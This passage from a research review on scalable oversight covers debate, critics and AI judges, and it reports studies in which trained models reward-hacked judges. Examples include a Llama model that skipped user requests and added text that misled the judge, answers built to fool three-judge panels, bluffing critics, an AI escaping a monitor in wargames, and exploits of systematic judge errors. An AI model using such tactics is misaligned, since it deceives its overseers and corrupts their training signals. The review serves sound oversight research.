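One of these problems was about a random walk. In a simple case, a walker starts in the middle of a line of three points and moves to a neighbouring point at random until it has visited both ends. The proposer's formula gives an average of 6 steps. A weak critique checked this case, also got 6 and so found no error, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique claimed that the answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

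The correct average is 5. The first step always reaches one end, and reaching the other takes another 4 steps on average. The stronger critique had found an input on which the formula fails but miscalculated the right answer, and it convinced the judge anyway. The verdict was correct, but a wrong number could also persuade such a judge to reject a good solution.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer. In their preliminary runs, debates with a frozen critic did no better than training without one, and sometimes did worse, but they give few details of these runs.

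The two findings are compatible if training and selection put different demands on a critic. In best-of-N, the proposer writes its solutions without feedback on what has worked before, and selection then picks among them. In reinforcement learning, the proposer can learn over thousands of examples what a fixed critic tends to miss and exploit this on every new problem. The fixed critic and frozen judge together act as a fixed reward, which Kenton and colleagues expect strong optimisation to exploit eventually. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect tricks that a model learns on one question and reuses on another.

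An untrained critic may therefore be enough when a developer is choosing among a few dozen answers, but not for long training runs. One could test this directly by training the same proposer against a fixed critic and against a learning critic that starts equally good, until one critic fails.

### Whether a misleading critic matters

Kenton and colleagues intend to use only the proposer's first answer after training. The critic is there to make the training reward more accurate, and users would never see its comments. The researchers compare the critic to a lawyer whose job is to argue one side as strongly as possible, whatever the truth. On this view, a critic that lies is not necessarily a problem, as long as the proposer learns to give correct and honest answers.

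The two mathematics experiments partly support this view. The Qwen proposer kept improving while its critic became less honest, and the Gemini proposer reached its usual peak even with a weak judge and a critic told to mislead. A developer who cares only about the first answer should judge the method by answer accuracy, and needn't stop just because judge accuracy falls.

The critic's honesty affects the quality of the reward. If the critic confidently attacks every solution, the judge has to work out which attacks are valid, and a weak judge may not manage it. A 150-word limit keeps the attacks short but may also exclude the detailed explanation needed to expose a subtle error. The proposer could then learn to make mistakes that take longer to explain.

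Kenton and colleagues want to prevent reward hacking partly because a model rewarded for cheating on one task may become more willing to cheat on others. A critic rewarded for bluffing seems to pose the same risk, especially when one model plays both proposer and critic. In their main debate runs, the proposer did not pick up the manipulative habits it had developed when trained alone. But they tested this only on mathematics, where bluffing is a poor way to reach the right answer. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce the risk but require twice the memory.

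The judge was told to decide only whether the final number was right, but a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When the critic finds a flawed step, the judge still has to work out whether the answer is wrong, which may require solving the whole problem. Debate is supposed to help a weak judge by letting it check only one disputed step, and part of that advantage is lost here.

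The critic's honesty would matter much more if developers used debates after training, for instance to catch bad behaviour by a model already in use. Kenton and colleagues suggest sometimes running the full debate to do this. A critic that attacks everything would then raise so many false alarms that people might start to ignore it.

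## How the judge's ability and way of deciding change the result

Most of the experiments so far kept the judge fixed and changed the models, but the judge's ability matters too. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge in their debate training, the model learned to exploit it faster, and an extra rebuttal made up for part of the weakness. Developers need to know how much more capable than its judge a model can become before oversight fails, and whether a better way of deciding can compensate for a judge's weakness.

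### How oversight declines as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this by treating oversight as a game between a guard, which oversees, and an opponent that tries to get past it. Models of different abilities played both roles, and each received separate Elo ratings as guard and opponent. As in Khan and colleagues' tournament, the difference between two ratings gives each side's predicted chance of winning.

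The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model plays perfectly. After a simple counting game showed this pattern, they studied four games that resemble oversight.

| Game | Guard | Opponent | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
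|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge | The debaters | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers | A hidden enemy among the players | Both improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | A code reviewer | A model that hides a flaw in a program | Both improve, the opponent faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor at a fictional AI company | The company's AI, which tries to escape | Monitors improve, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

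In the debates, two models argued for three rounds about questions from four datasets, including QuALITY, and the judge could not see the source text. More capable judges did better on three of the four datasets. The debaters' ability made almost no difference to the judges' accuracy, which Engels and colleagues expected because the debaters work against each other. So the truth advantage did not grow with the debaters' strength, whereas it had in Khan and colleagues' study. But the debates covered only 20 questions from each dataset, probably too few to detect a modest improvement.

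In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked. The flaws that worked were no harder to detect than those of weaker models, so stronger opponents were not necessarily better at deceiving.

The last column of the table describes a guard that has to oversee a model 400 Arena points above it. With a gap that large, people on Chatbot Arena should prefer the stronger model's reply about 91% of the time. The guard can cross the gap in steps by overseeing a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the trusted guard for the next one. But every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

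Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. If the guard directly oversees a model 400 points more capable, it succeeds 50% of the time. If it instead oversees a model halfway between them, which then oversees the stronger model, each step has a 76% chance of success, and both succeed 58% of the time. Using three steps lowers this to 56%. Without the guard's 400-point advantage, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. Intermediate models therefore help when the game already favours the guard. The percentages in the table assume the best number of steps for each game.

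In debate, a judge 400 points behind the debaters has an estimated success rate of 51.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The figures for the other games are much lower, but a guard that acts at random in those games almost never wins. Success generally falls as the gap in ability grows, and in debate it settles at about 50%.

The estimates depend on strong assumptions. The tested models spanned only 274 Arena points, so estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data, and the researchers assumed that no rating would level off. They also treated the steps as independent and relied on instructions to make the opponents deceptive. The ability scale is based on people's approval of chatbot replies, so it may partly measure how well a model pleases people. The trends within each game are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

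### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

A simpler test measures how often one model notices another's mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning to 15 models, ranging from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. Every model then judged solutions from all 15. The solvers had not been trained to win the judges' approval and had no opponents.

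As the solver models became stronger, judges rejected a much smaller share of their wrong answers and accepted a slightly larger share of their right ones. Problem difficulty does not seem to explain the missed mistakes, because it had no consistent effect on how often judges rejected wrong answers. It mainly made judges more likely to reject right answers. So the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that judges accept, can rise with the gap in ability between model and judge even if the model never learns to persuade. But a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so judges may still accept fewer wrong answers in total.

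More capable judges were generally better, but how much better depended on the difficulty of the problem. On easy problems, a judge's ability to solve problems itself made little difference. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with that ability, and on hard ones it improved only once the ability passed a threshold. GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful than a model with 7 billion parameters, because neither could filter out many wrong answers. This happened when the solver was strong or the problems were very easy or very hard.

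The gap in ability between the judge and the stronger model can also be too small for oversight methods to show a benefit. Carro and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain their mixed results with commercial models, where the debaters were only slightly more capable than the judges. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

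### Misleading a judge that can solve the problem

A judge can be much better at a task than the model and still accept its mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) showed this with school mathematics. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without an answer key. Training then made the model more likely to give answers like those it had accepted and less likely to give answers like those it had rejected.

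Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer in a short fixed format without reasoning first. On 1,319 new questions, the judge's approval rose from 72% before training to 94% after, while answer accuracy stayed at about 20%. The same Qwen model could solve 93% of these problems when it worked them out itself, so it could have caught most of the errors. But in one training run, its false positive rate rose from 65% to 91%.

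The wrong answers were generally neat and short, with faulty arithmetic. They also misled judges that had played no part in the training. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 57% of the model's wrong answers before the training and 77% afterwards. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. A panel that accepted an answer only if all three judges did still accepted 55% of the wrong ones.

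Using that panel as the training reward did not help. By the end of training, the panel accepted 73% of the model's wrong answers, up from 41%, because the model had learned to satisfy all three judges at once. Zhou argues that judges who look at a finished answer respond mostly to how plausible it seems, so an answer that convinces one will probably convince the others.

When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not become inflated and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's reward had caused the inflation. With a Gemma model as both solver and judge, approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs, but not in the other two.

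The low accuracy also made the result more dramatic. If $A$ is answer accuracy, then

$$\text{approval}-A=(1-A)\times\text{false positive rate}-A\times\text{share of right answers rejected}$$

A judge can overrate a model only by accepting its wrong answers, so the difference between the model's judged accuracy and its true accuracy, $A$, cannot exceed $1-A$. At 20% accuracy the limit is about 80 points, and the measured difference was 74. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, they were right 76–88% of the time and the difference was only 9 to 13 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that a model often gets wrong, including those at the edge of its ability.

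### Answering before judging

Zhou ran two tests in which the same Qwen judge assessed a model's answers to a sample of 128 questions. In the first, Zhou told the judge to recalculate the answer and reject the model's if unsure, but the false positive rate was still 71.9%. In the second, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the model's answer throughout.

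Suppose a judge commits to its own answer and accepts the model's only if the two match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so if it solves a share $s$ of the problems independently, its false positive rate is at most $1-s$. For a judge that solves 93%, the limit is 7%. With the recalculation prompt, the rate was ten times that limit, so the judge cannot have been working independently. Zhou concludes that seeing the model's answer was influencing the judge's calculations.

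The same reasoning explains why the method depends on ability. Under strict matching, the judge accepts a right answer only when it solves the problem itself, so $p_C=s$, while $p_I$ is at most $1-s$. If the judge is equally good at the problems the model gets right and wrong, the gap that rewards correct answers is

$$p_C-p_I\ \ge\ s-(1-s)=2s-1$$

With $s=0.93$, a right answer earns at least 0.86 more than a wrong one. This guaranteed minimum falls to 0.34 at $s=0.67$, roughly the share that the judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study could solve, and to zero at $s=0.5$. The actual difference can be larger, because two solvers who are both wrong may give different wrong answers.

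When a question has only two options, a judge that accepts a model's answer only if it matches the judge's own learns nothing from the model. Suppose the question is what Russell fears most, and the options are losing his mind and being lost and alone. A judge that has already chosen losing his mind will accept a model that gives that answer and reject one that gives the other. The verdict is the judge's original answer in both cases, so the judge gets no help with questions it cannot answer itself.

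In Zhou's programming experiment, making the judge commit to its own solution first reduced overapproval by a stronger judge but increased it for a weaker one. A model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge chose among them. When the same small model was the judge, the approval rate of the chosen programs was 58.8 percentage points higher than the share that worked. Committing first increased this gap to 63.7 points, because the judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, it reduced the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points. Programs are also harder to compare than numbers, since two correct programs can look very different.

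Zhou also used a stricter version of the method as a training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the model's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. But the model's accuracy hardly changed, so a reward that resisted hacking was not enough to teach the model to solve more problems. Training also made the judges in the image experiment harder to hack, but it required an answer key, which the judge doesn't need when it commits to its own answer first.

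People may benefit from making their own judgment before seeing AI advice, even if they can change it afterward. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 160 student teachers at a Chinese university. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 80 judged classroom situations before seeing AI advice, and 80 saw the advice first. Half of the advice was misleading. Everyone could revise their decision, so those who judged first could still learn from the AI.

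When the advice was misleading, those who had judged first had 1.9 times the odds of making a correct final decision and 60% lower odds of copying the advice completely. When the advice was good, their odds of being correct were 18% lower, but this could be due to chance. Yan did not design the study to show that judging first has no drawbacks. Also, a panel of experts decided which answers were correct, and other teachers might reasonably disagree with some of those decisions.

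### Judges that reason before scoring

Committing to an answer works best when answers can be checked for a match, which isn't possible for essays or most everyday requests. For these tasks, a developer might instead have the judge reason at length before giving a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a broad collection of user requests, most of which have no single correct response.

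In one study, researchers treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen judges to give the same scores, from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained three small language models to earn high scores from the Qwen judges, and used the reference judge to check whether the models' responses had really improved.

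All the models trained with judges that did not reason showed the usual pattern of reward hacking. Their scores from the training judge rose to nearly the maximum, while their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. Larger judges, of up to 14 billion parameters, delayed this but did not prevent it. Giving the judge a list of criteria for each request did not prevent it either.

With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply. A developer who saw only these scores would have thought the training was a success.

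The researchers then read more than 100 responses from one of the trained models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It had learned to avoid doing what the user asked and to add text that misled the judge about the task and the quality of the response, and it did this in every response they read. The reference judge kept giving the responses high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn it about this strategy.

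The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a standard competitor. The small Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On the benchmark's harder general requests it scored only 39.1%, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses reached 86.2%. The other two small models scored much lower on the benchmark.

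A weaker model can therefore mislead a stronger judge. The Llama model was far less capable than GPT-4.1, and Zhou's model got most problems wrong while its judge could solve nearly all of them. A large gap in ability makes honest mistakes harder to spot, but closing the gap does not remove the judge's weaknesses.

The choice of training judge seems to explain why the trick carried over to the reference judge. Reasoning judges that had not learned from the reference judge's reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking, in which only the training judge gave high scores. Judges that reasoned in about 43 tokens instead of 980 also gave worse results. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning was essential. One plausible explanation is that the small judges learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so the same tricks fooled both.

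The usual test of a judge, its agreement with a reference judge on existing responses, did not predict its effect in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored slightly higher on this test than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet the two had very different effects in training. The test covers what models usually write, but training leads them towards responses that it never included.

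### Letting the models settle the question

A weak judge could also leave more of the work to the models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two models answer a question independently and then discuss their disagreement. In each turn, both models look for the fact or step on which they differ, and then either keep their answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads it and decides. In the comparison debates, the models must defend their original answers throughout.

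The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two paired models had disagreed and one had been right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time after a collaborative discussion and 49.2% after a debate. Judges did better after collaboration in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and dataset.

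Whether collaboration or debate worked better depended on the judge's ability. In a further test with GPT-4o and Claude, the researchers ranked judges by how well they did without help. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can follow a debate and learn from it, while weaker judges find it easier to check a conclusion the models have already reached.

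There is a simpler explanation. When the models agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it was hardly judging at all. Let $T$ be the share of questions on which both models end up with the right answer, $D$ the share on which they still disagree, and $q$ the chance that the judge picks the right side of a dispute. Then

$$\text{judge accuracy}\approx T+Dq$$

In a debate the models never agree, so accuracy is just $q$, the judge's accuracy at settling disputes. In the collaborative version the models disagreed at most 4% of the time ($D$), so whoever judged, accuracy was close to $T$, the accuracy of the answers the models agreed on. Collaboration is therefore more accurate than debate only when $q$ is lower than $T$.

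The benefit of collaborative discussion depended heavily on which models were talking. Overall, a judge who always followed the better model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than after a collaborative discussion. For GPT-4o and Claude, collaboration also did worse than showing the judge separate arguments from each model (56.5% against 59.3%). For GLM and Kimi, it did much better than separate arguments (67.6% against 54.6%) and slightly better than the stronger model alone.

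Models could also persuade each other of the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap. When GPT-4o took part, 36% of its changes of answer were from right to wrong, and 50% were from wrong to right. The models were nearly as confident when they switched to or kept a wrong answer as when they were right, so their stated confidence did little to help the judge spot errors.

The study excluded questions on which both models started with the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the judge has no disagreement to resolve and will probably accept it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. Agreement between two models may therefore become weaker evidence as they improve, even though people will have more reason to rely on it.

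Two models could also both benefit from a false answer, for instance one that hides a flaw in their work. The collaborative method assumes that the models are trying to find the truth, and the researchers say it is as vulnerable as debate when they aren't. They tested it only with ordinary models, without additional training. If developers rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted their agreed answer, quickly agreeing on something plausible might be the easiest way to earn the reward. Debate discourages this by rewarding each model for exposing the other's errors, as long as the two really compete.

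## Whether people judge debates better than AI models do

Every experiment that trained debaters against a judge used an AI judge, and so did most comparisons of stronger and weaker debaters. Whether their results apply to people depends partly on what it means to judge better. It can mean giving more correct verdicts or gaining more from reading a debate, and a judge that does better on one measure doesn't always do better on the other.

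On questions about stories that the judges could not read, people were more accurate than AI judges under every protocol that Khan and colleagues tried. People beat GPT-4-Turbo by 12 percentage points both with and without a debate, so debate raised the accuracy of both by about the same amount. On that task, the AI judge's gain was a good predictor of how much debate would help people. AI judges' gains have been much worse predictors on questions about facts that the judges may have learned in training.

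### Who gains from reading a debate

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Neither copy had any text that the judge couldn't see.

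The experiment had five versions and 507 participants, each of whom judged only one question or one debate. They chose a statement, read the debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The table shows four of the versions. In the last two, people then discussed the question in a group, but the figures are from before the discussion.

| Version | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
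| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

In the fifth version, people read a debate and then answered a question about a related subtopic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand, but this difference was not significant either.

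The first row is the main evidence that debate helps people, and it is weaker than it looks. People chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and this group started below that. If everyone had ignored the debate and guessed again, accuracy would have risen by about 9 points. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right at the end, which could easily happen by guessing (p is about 0.18 on a simple binomial test).

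The comparison with consultancy has a similar problem. Debate raised accuracy by 16.3 points and consultancy lowered it by 2.5, a difference of almost 19 points, but the consultancy group started 10 points higher. The two groups' final accuracies differ by only 9 points, which is not statistically significant for groups of 92 and 80 people (p is about 0.24).

The other two debate groups strengthen the case. Across all three groups, the accuracy of about 324 people rose from 48% to 59%, and guessing is unlikely to explain the 59%. About 10 points is therefore probably a better estimate of the gain than the 16 points in the first row.

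The AI judges started out much more accurate than the people, presumably because their training data had covered many of the facts. Of the five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 changed significantly after reading the debates, gaining about 5.5 points (p = 0.044), although Claude Sonnet 4's drop was close to significant (p = 0.068). The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < 0.01). People gained more from the debates than the AI judges did, though a judge that starts at 93%, as Gemini 3 Flash did, has little room to improve. The commercial models still gave more correct verdicts, with all five ending between 79% and 96%, far above the people.

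To remove this head start, Carro and colleagues told the AI judges to hold a true or false general belief about each topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This lowered the commercial models' starting accuracy to 50–54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points (p < 0.001) and GPT-4o's by 7 (p = 0.022), roughly as much as it helped people. It barely changed the accuracy of the other three models.

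A model playing a mistaken person may not respond to evidence as a real one would. Carro and colleagues instructed the AI judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave them good reason, and they concede that the models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. The experiment is stronger evidence that AI judges are unreliable substitutes for people than that people judge debates well.

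### Judges who already hold a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 with sceptical ones. The claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued about the claims with access to reference sources, and judges could question it over three rounds.

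| Judges' starting view | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Its lead over consultancy was larger among people with mainstream views because consultants made them less accurate but made sceptics slightly more accurate. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, it changed the minds of about 60% of the mainstream judges and 39% of the sceptics. The study doesn't establish why, but people who trust scientific authority may also be more willing to trust an AI model that cites papers.

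Across both groups, judges sided with the consultant about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. The formula for a model arguing alone gives an accuracy of about 60% for this 21-point gap, which matches the observed accuracy.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is much worse. Both sets of figures come from 896 sessions with only 68 people, so the results depend more on individual judges than the number of sessions suggests.

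The AI judges in this study did about as well as people after a debate (69.8%), and better (78.5%) when the researchers gave them personas that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. Carro and colleagues found no such benefit from assigning beliefs. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so their evidence about people is limited to claims about COVID-19.

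### Knowing what the AI thinks

Judges may also favour an answer because they know an AI model gave it. Recchia and colleagues studied this using GPT-4's actual answers, three quarters of which were right. A judge who always deferred to the model would therefore be right 75% of the time, and an oversight method is useful only if it does better than that.

In their first experiment, reading the model's arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, but not overall. As in Kenton and colleagues' open debates, it is hard to improve overall accuracy when most answers are right. In this experiment, a one-point loss of accuracy on the right answers would cancel a three-point gain on the wrong ones.

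In the second experiment, checking the model's answers online made people more confident even in the wrong ones, perhaps because they searched for the claims they had just read.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people alone. The original researchers had attributed this partly to the participants' questioning of the chatbot. But on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. Still, people could have beaten the model without being able to judge its arguments, by answering the questions they knew and accepting its answers to the rest. That strategy will stop working once models know everything the judges know.

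These results suggest that judges should form their own view before they see an AI's answer, but the order wasn't tested, because everyone in the first experiment gave an estimate beforehand. Yan's experiment with student teachers compared judging before and after seeing the AI's advice, and people who judged first were less likely to follow it when it was misleading. For debate, the equivalent precaution is to hide which side the model would have chosen. This would be hard in the newer designs, where a proposer defends its own answer and a critic attacks it.

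### Style and speaking order

A debater can expose an opponent's false claim but may not be able to undo the effect of the opponent's persuasive style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about four detective stories that the judges had not read. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a manipulative style and kept the other side's speeches the same. The side using the manipulative style might make its speeches longer, use professional-sounding jargon, rely on logical fallacies, or keep returning to the first thing the judge had heard.

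These styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of people could say which side was using the style. Those who could were less likely to choose that side (48% against 63%), though people who already disbelieved a speaker may have been quicker to notice the style.

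Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They chose the first speaker's suspect 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% when that speaker was wrong, so being right gave the first speaker almost no advantage. However, each story always had the same speaking order, so the difference could instead arise because two stories were easy and two were hard. The researchers had also picked the innocent suspects whom earlier readers most often believed guilty.

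The study probably overstates how much these styles would affect a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. Also, only one side used the style, whereas two equally skilled debaters would probably both use it, which might cancel out much of the effect. However, a debater in training would similarly keep whatever had worked on its judge. The results also show that tricks chosen for their effect on AI judges can work on people. No one tested the discarded debates on people, so it is unclear how closely AI and human judges agree about what is persuasive.

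People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether checklists or instructions could draw judges' attention to such evidence.

### Mistakes that a debater can seek out

A judge's random errors are fairly harmless, because asking the judge several times and taking the most common verdict removes most of them. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they recur every time. Carro and colleagues report that *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that such errors could let a dishonest debater win.

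The danger is greatest in the kind of debate that divides a claim into smaller ones until the judge can settle one of them, as in the example of counting primes. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of simple claims, and Alice can divide her false claim in 200 different ways, each of which leaves the judge with a different simple claim to settle. If the judge's errors are scattered at random among those claims, the chance that at least one of them will fool the judge is

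$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

Bob can point to the false part every time and still lose, because Alice can choose a division whose false part the judge will believe. A judge who is 99% accurate on ordinary questions may therefore be wrong about most of the questions a skilled liar brings up.

The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a possible defence. Bob may overrule the judge on a small share of questions of his choosing, say 1%. Alice can then win only with an argument that would still hold if the judge were wrong about any 1% of the questions. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

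The defence also depends on which questions the 1% refers to. Trained debaters may lead judges to strange questions that people rarely face, and these could all fall within 1% of ordinary questions. Judges' accuracy on ordinary questions would then be a poor guide to their accuracy in a debate. A commenter added that nobody can measure the judges' error rate on questions without known answers. The post's author replied that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison.

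### Whether a jury helps

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that a varied jury could reduce the risk. The usual argument for juries goes back to Condorcet in 1785. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2-2p^3$$

If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability $p=0.6$, the majority is right 65% of the time. With seven such judges, this rises to 71%. But if $p=0.4$, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy when most judges are wrong. A debater that exploits a mistake most people make creates this situation, and a jury then helps only if enough of its members don't share the mistake.

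Voting gave the best results for people in Carro and colleagues' study. When the researchers combined the verdicts of people who had judged separately, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before reading a debate to 62.5% afterward. With more weight given to more confident people, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both increases). This is close to what the formula gives for three independent people who are each right 60% of the time. The percentages imply 72 groups, so weighting by confidence added only two correct verdicts to the final total. Even so, across the debates in two of the human experiments, people were right 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, compared with 61.3% overall.

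Discussing the debate with one another did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

AI juries gain less from voting because their members tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes of jurors drawn from the same Qwen3 models. For one of those models, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one juror to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Mixing models does not solve the problem. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three different models scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best judge did better alone than in a panel, because the weaker judges repeated one another's errors and outvoted it.

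Discussion can make panels of AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, told some copies to hold a true belief and others a false one, and gave one side a one-judge majority. When a panel of three had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). When consensus was not required, judges in the minority still sometimes adopted the majority's view, and those who were right did so more often than those who were wrong (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% against 8.6% in panels of seven).

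Panels that mixed different models and personas showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, 11.1% of correct minorities gave in, compared with 27.8% of incorrect ones, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). This supports the case for varied juries, but the researchers changed the models and personas together, so either could explain the result. They did not test voting with the mixed panels. The uniform panels' drift towards wrong answers may also be an artefact of the experiment, since a model told to hold a false belief might defend it more stubbornly than one told to hold a true belief.

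None of these juries faced debaters that had learned to exploit them. Zhou's panel of three different AI judges did face such a debater in the experiment on school mathematics, where a single model learned to satisfy all three. Three people from different backgrounds might share fewer weaknesses, but none of these studies tested this by training a debater against human judges.

### Debaters trained on people's verdicts

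In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described a plan to train debaters by reinforcement learning on human judges' confidence. The judges would first practise extensively on questions with known answers, then move on to harder ones. One of Bowman's main doubts was whether people have blind spots that no amount of practice can remove. In the New York University experiment with skilled human debaters, judges had confidently chosen the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions, even after a project lasting several months.

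None of the studies covered here carried out this plan at length. Khan and colleagues did not train their debaters, Wen and colleagues' trained models had no opponent, and Kenton and colleagues took their rewards from an AI judge. Arnesen and colleagues came closer in 2024 by using an AI judge trained on people's verdicts. A debater trained against such a judge can still learn to exploit errors that people don't make, and it won't encounter some of the errors that people do make.

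A direct test would train debaters on human verdicts, or on a reward model that researchers keep updating with new human verdicts, and continue well past the point where AI judges begin to fail. New judges would then assess debates from different stages of training without knowing which stage each came from. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' study used capitals and bold type, which might irritate people and lead them to stop believing it. Training on their verdicts would then discourage such tactics. But it might equally teach the critic subtler tactics, like the ones most people failed to notice in Liu and colleagues' debates.
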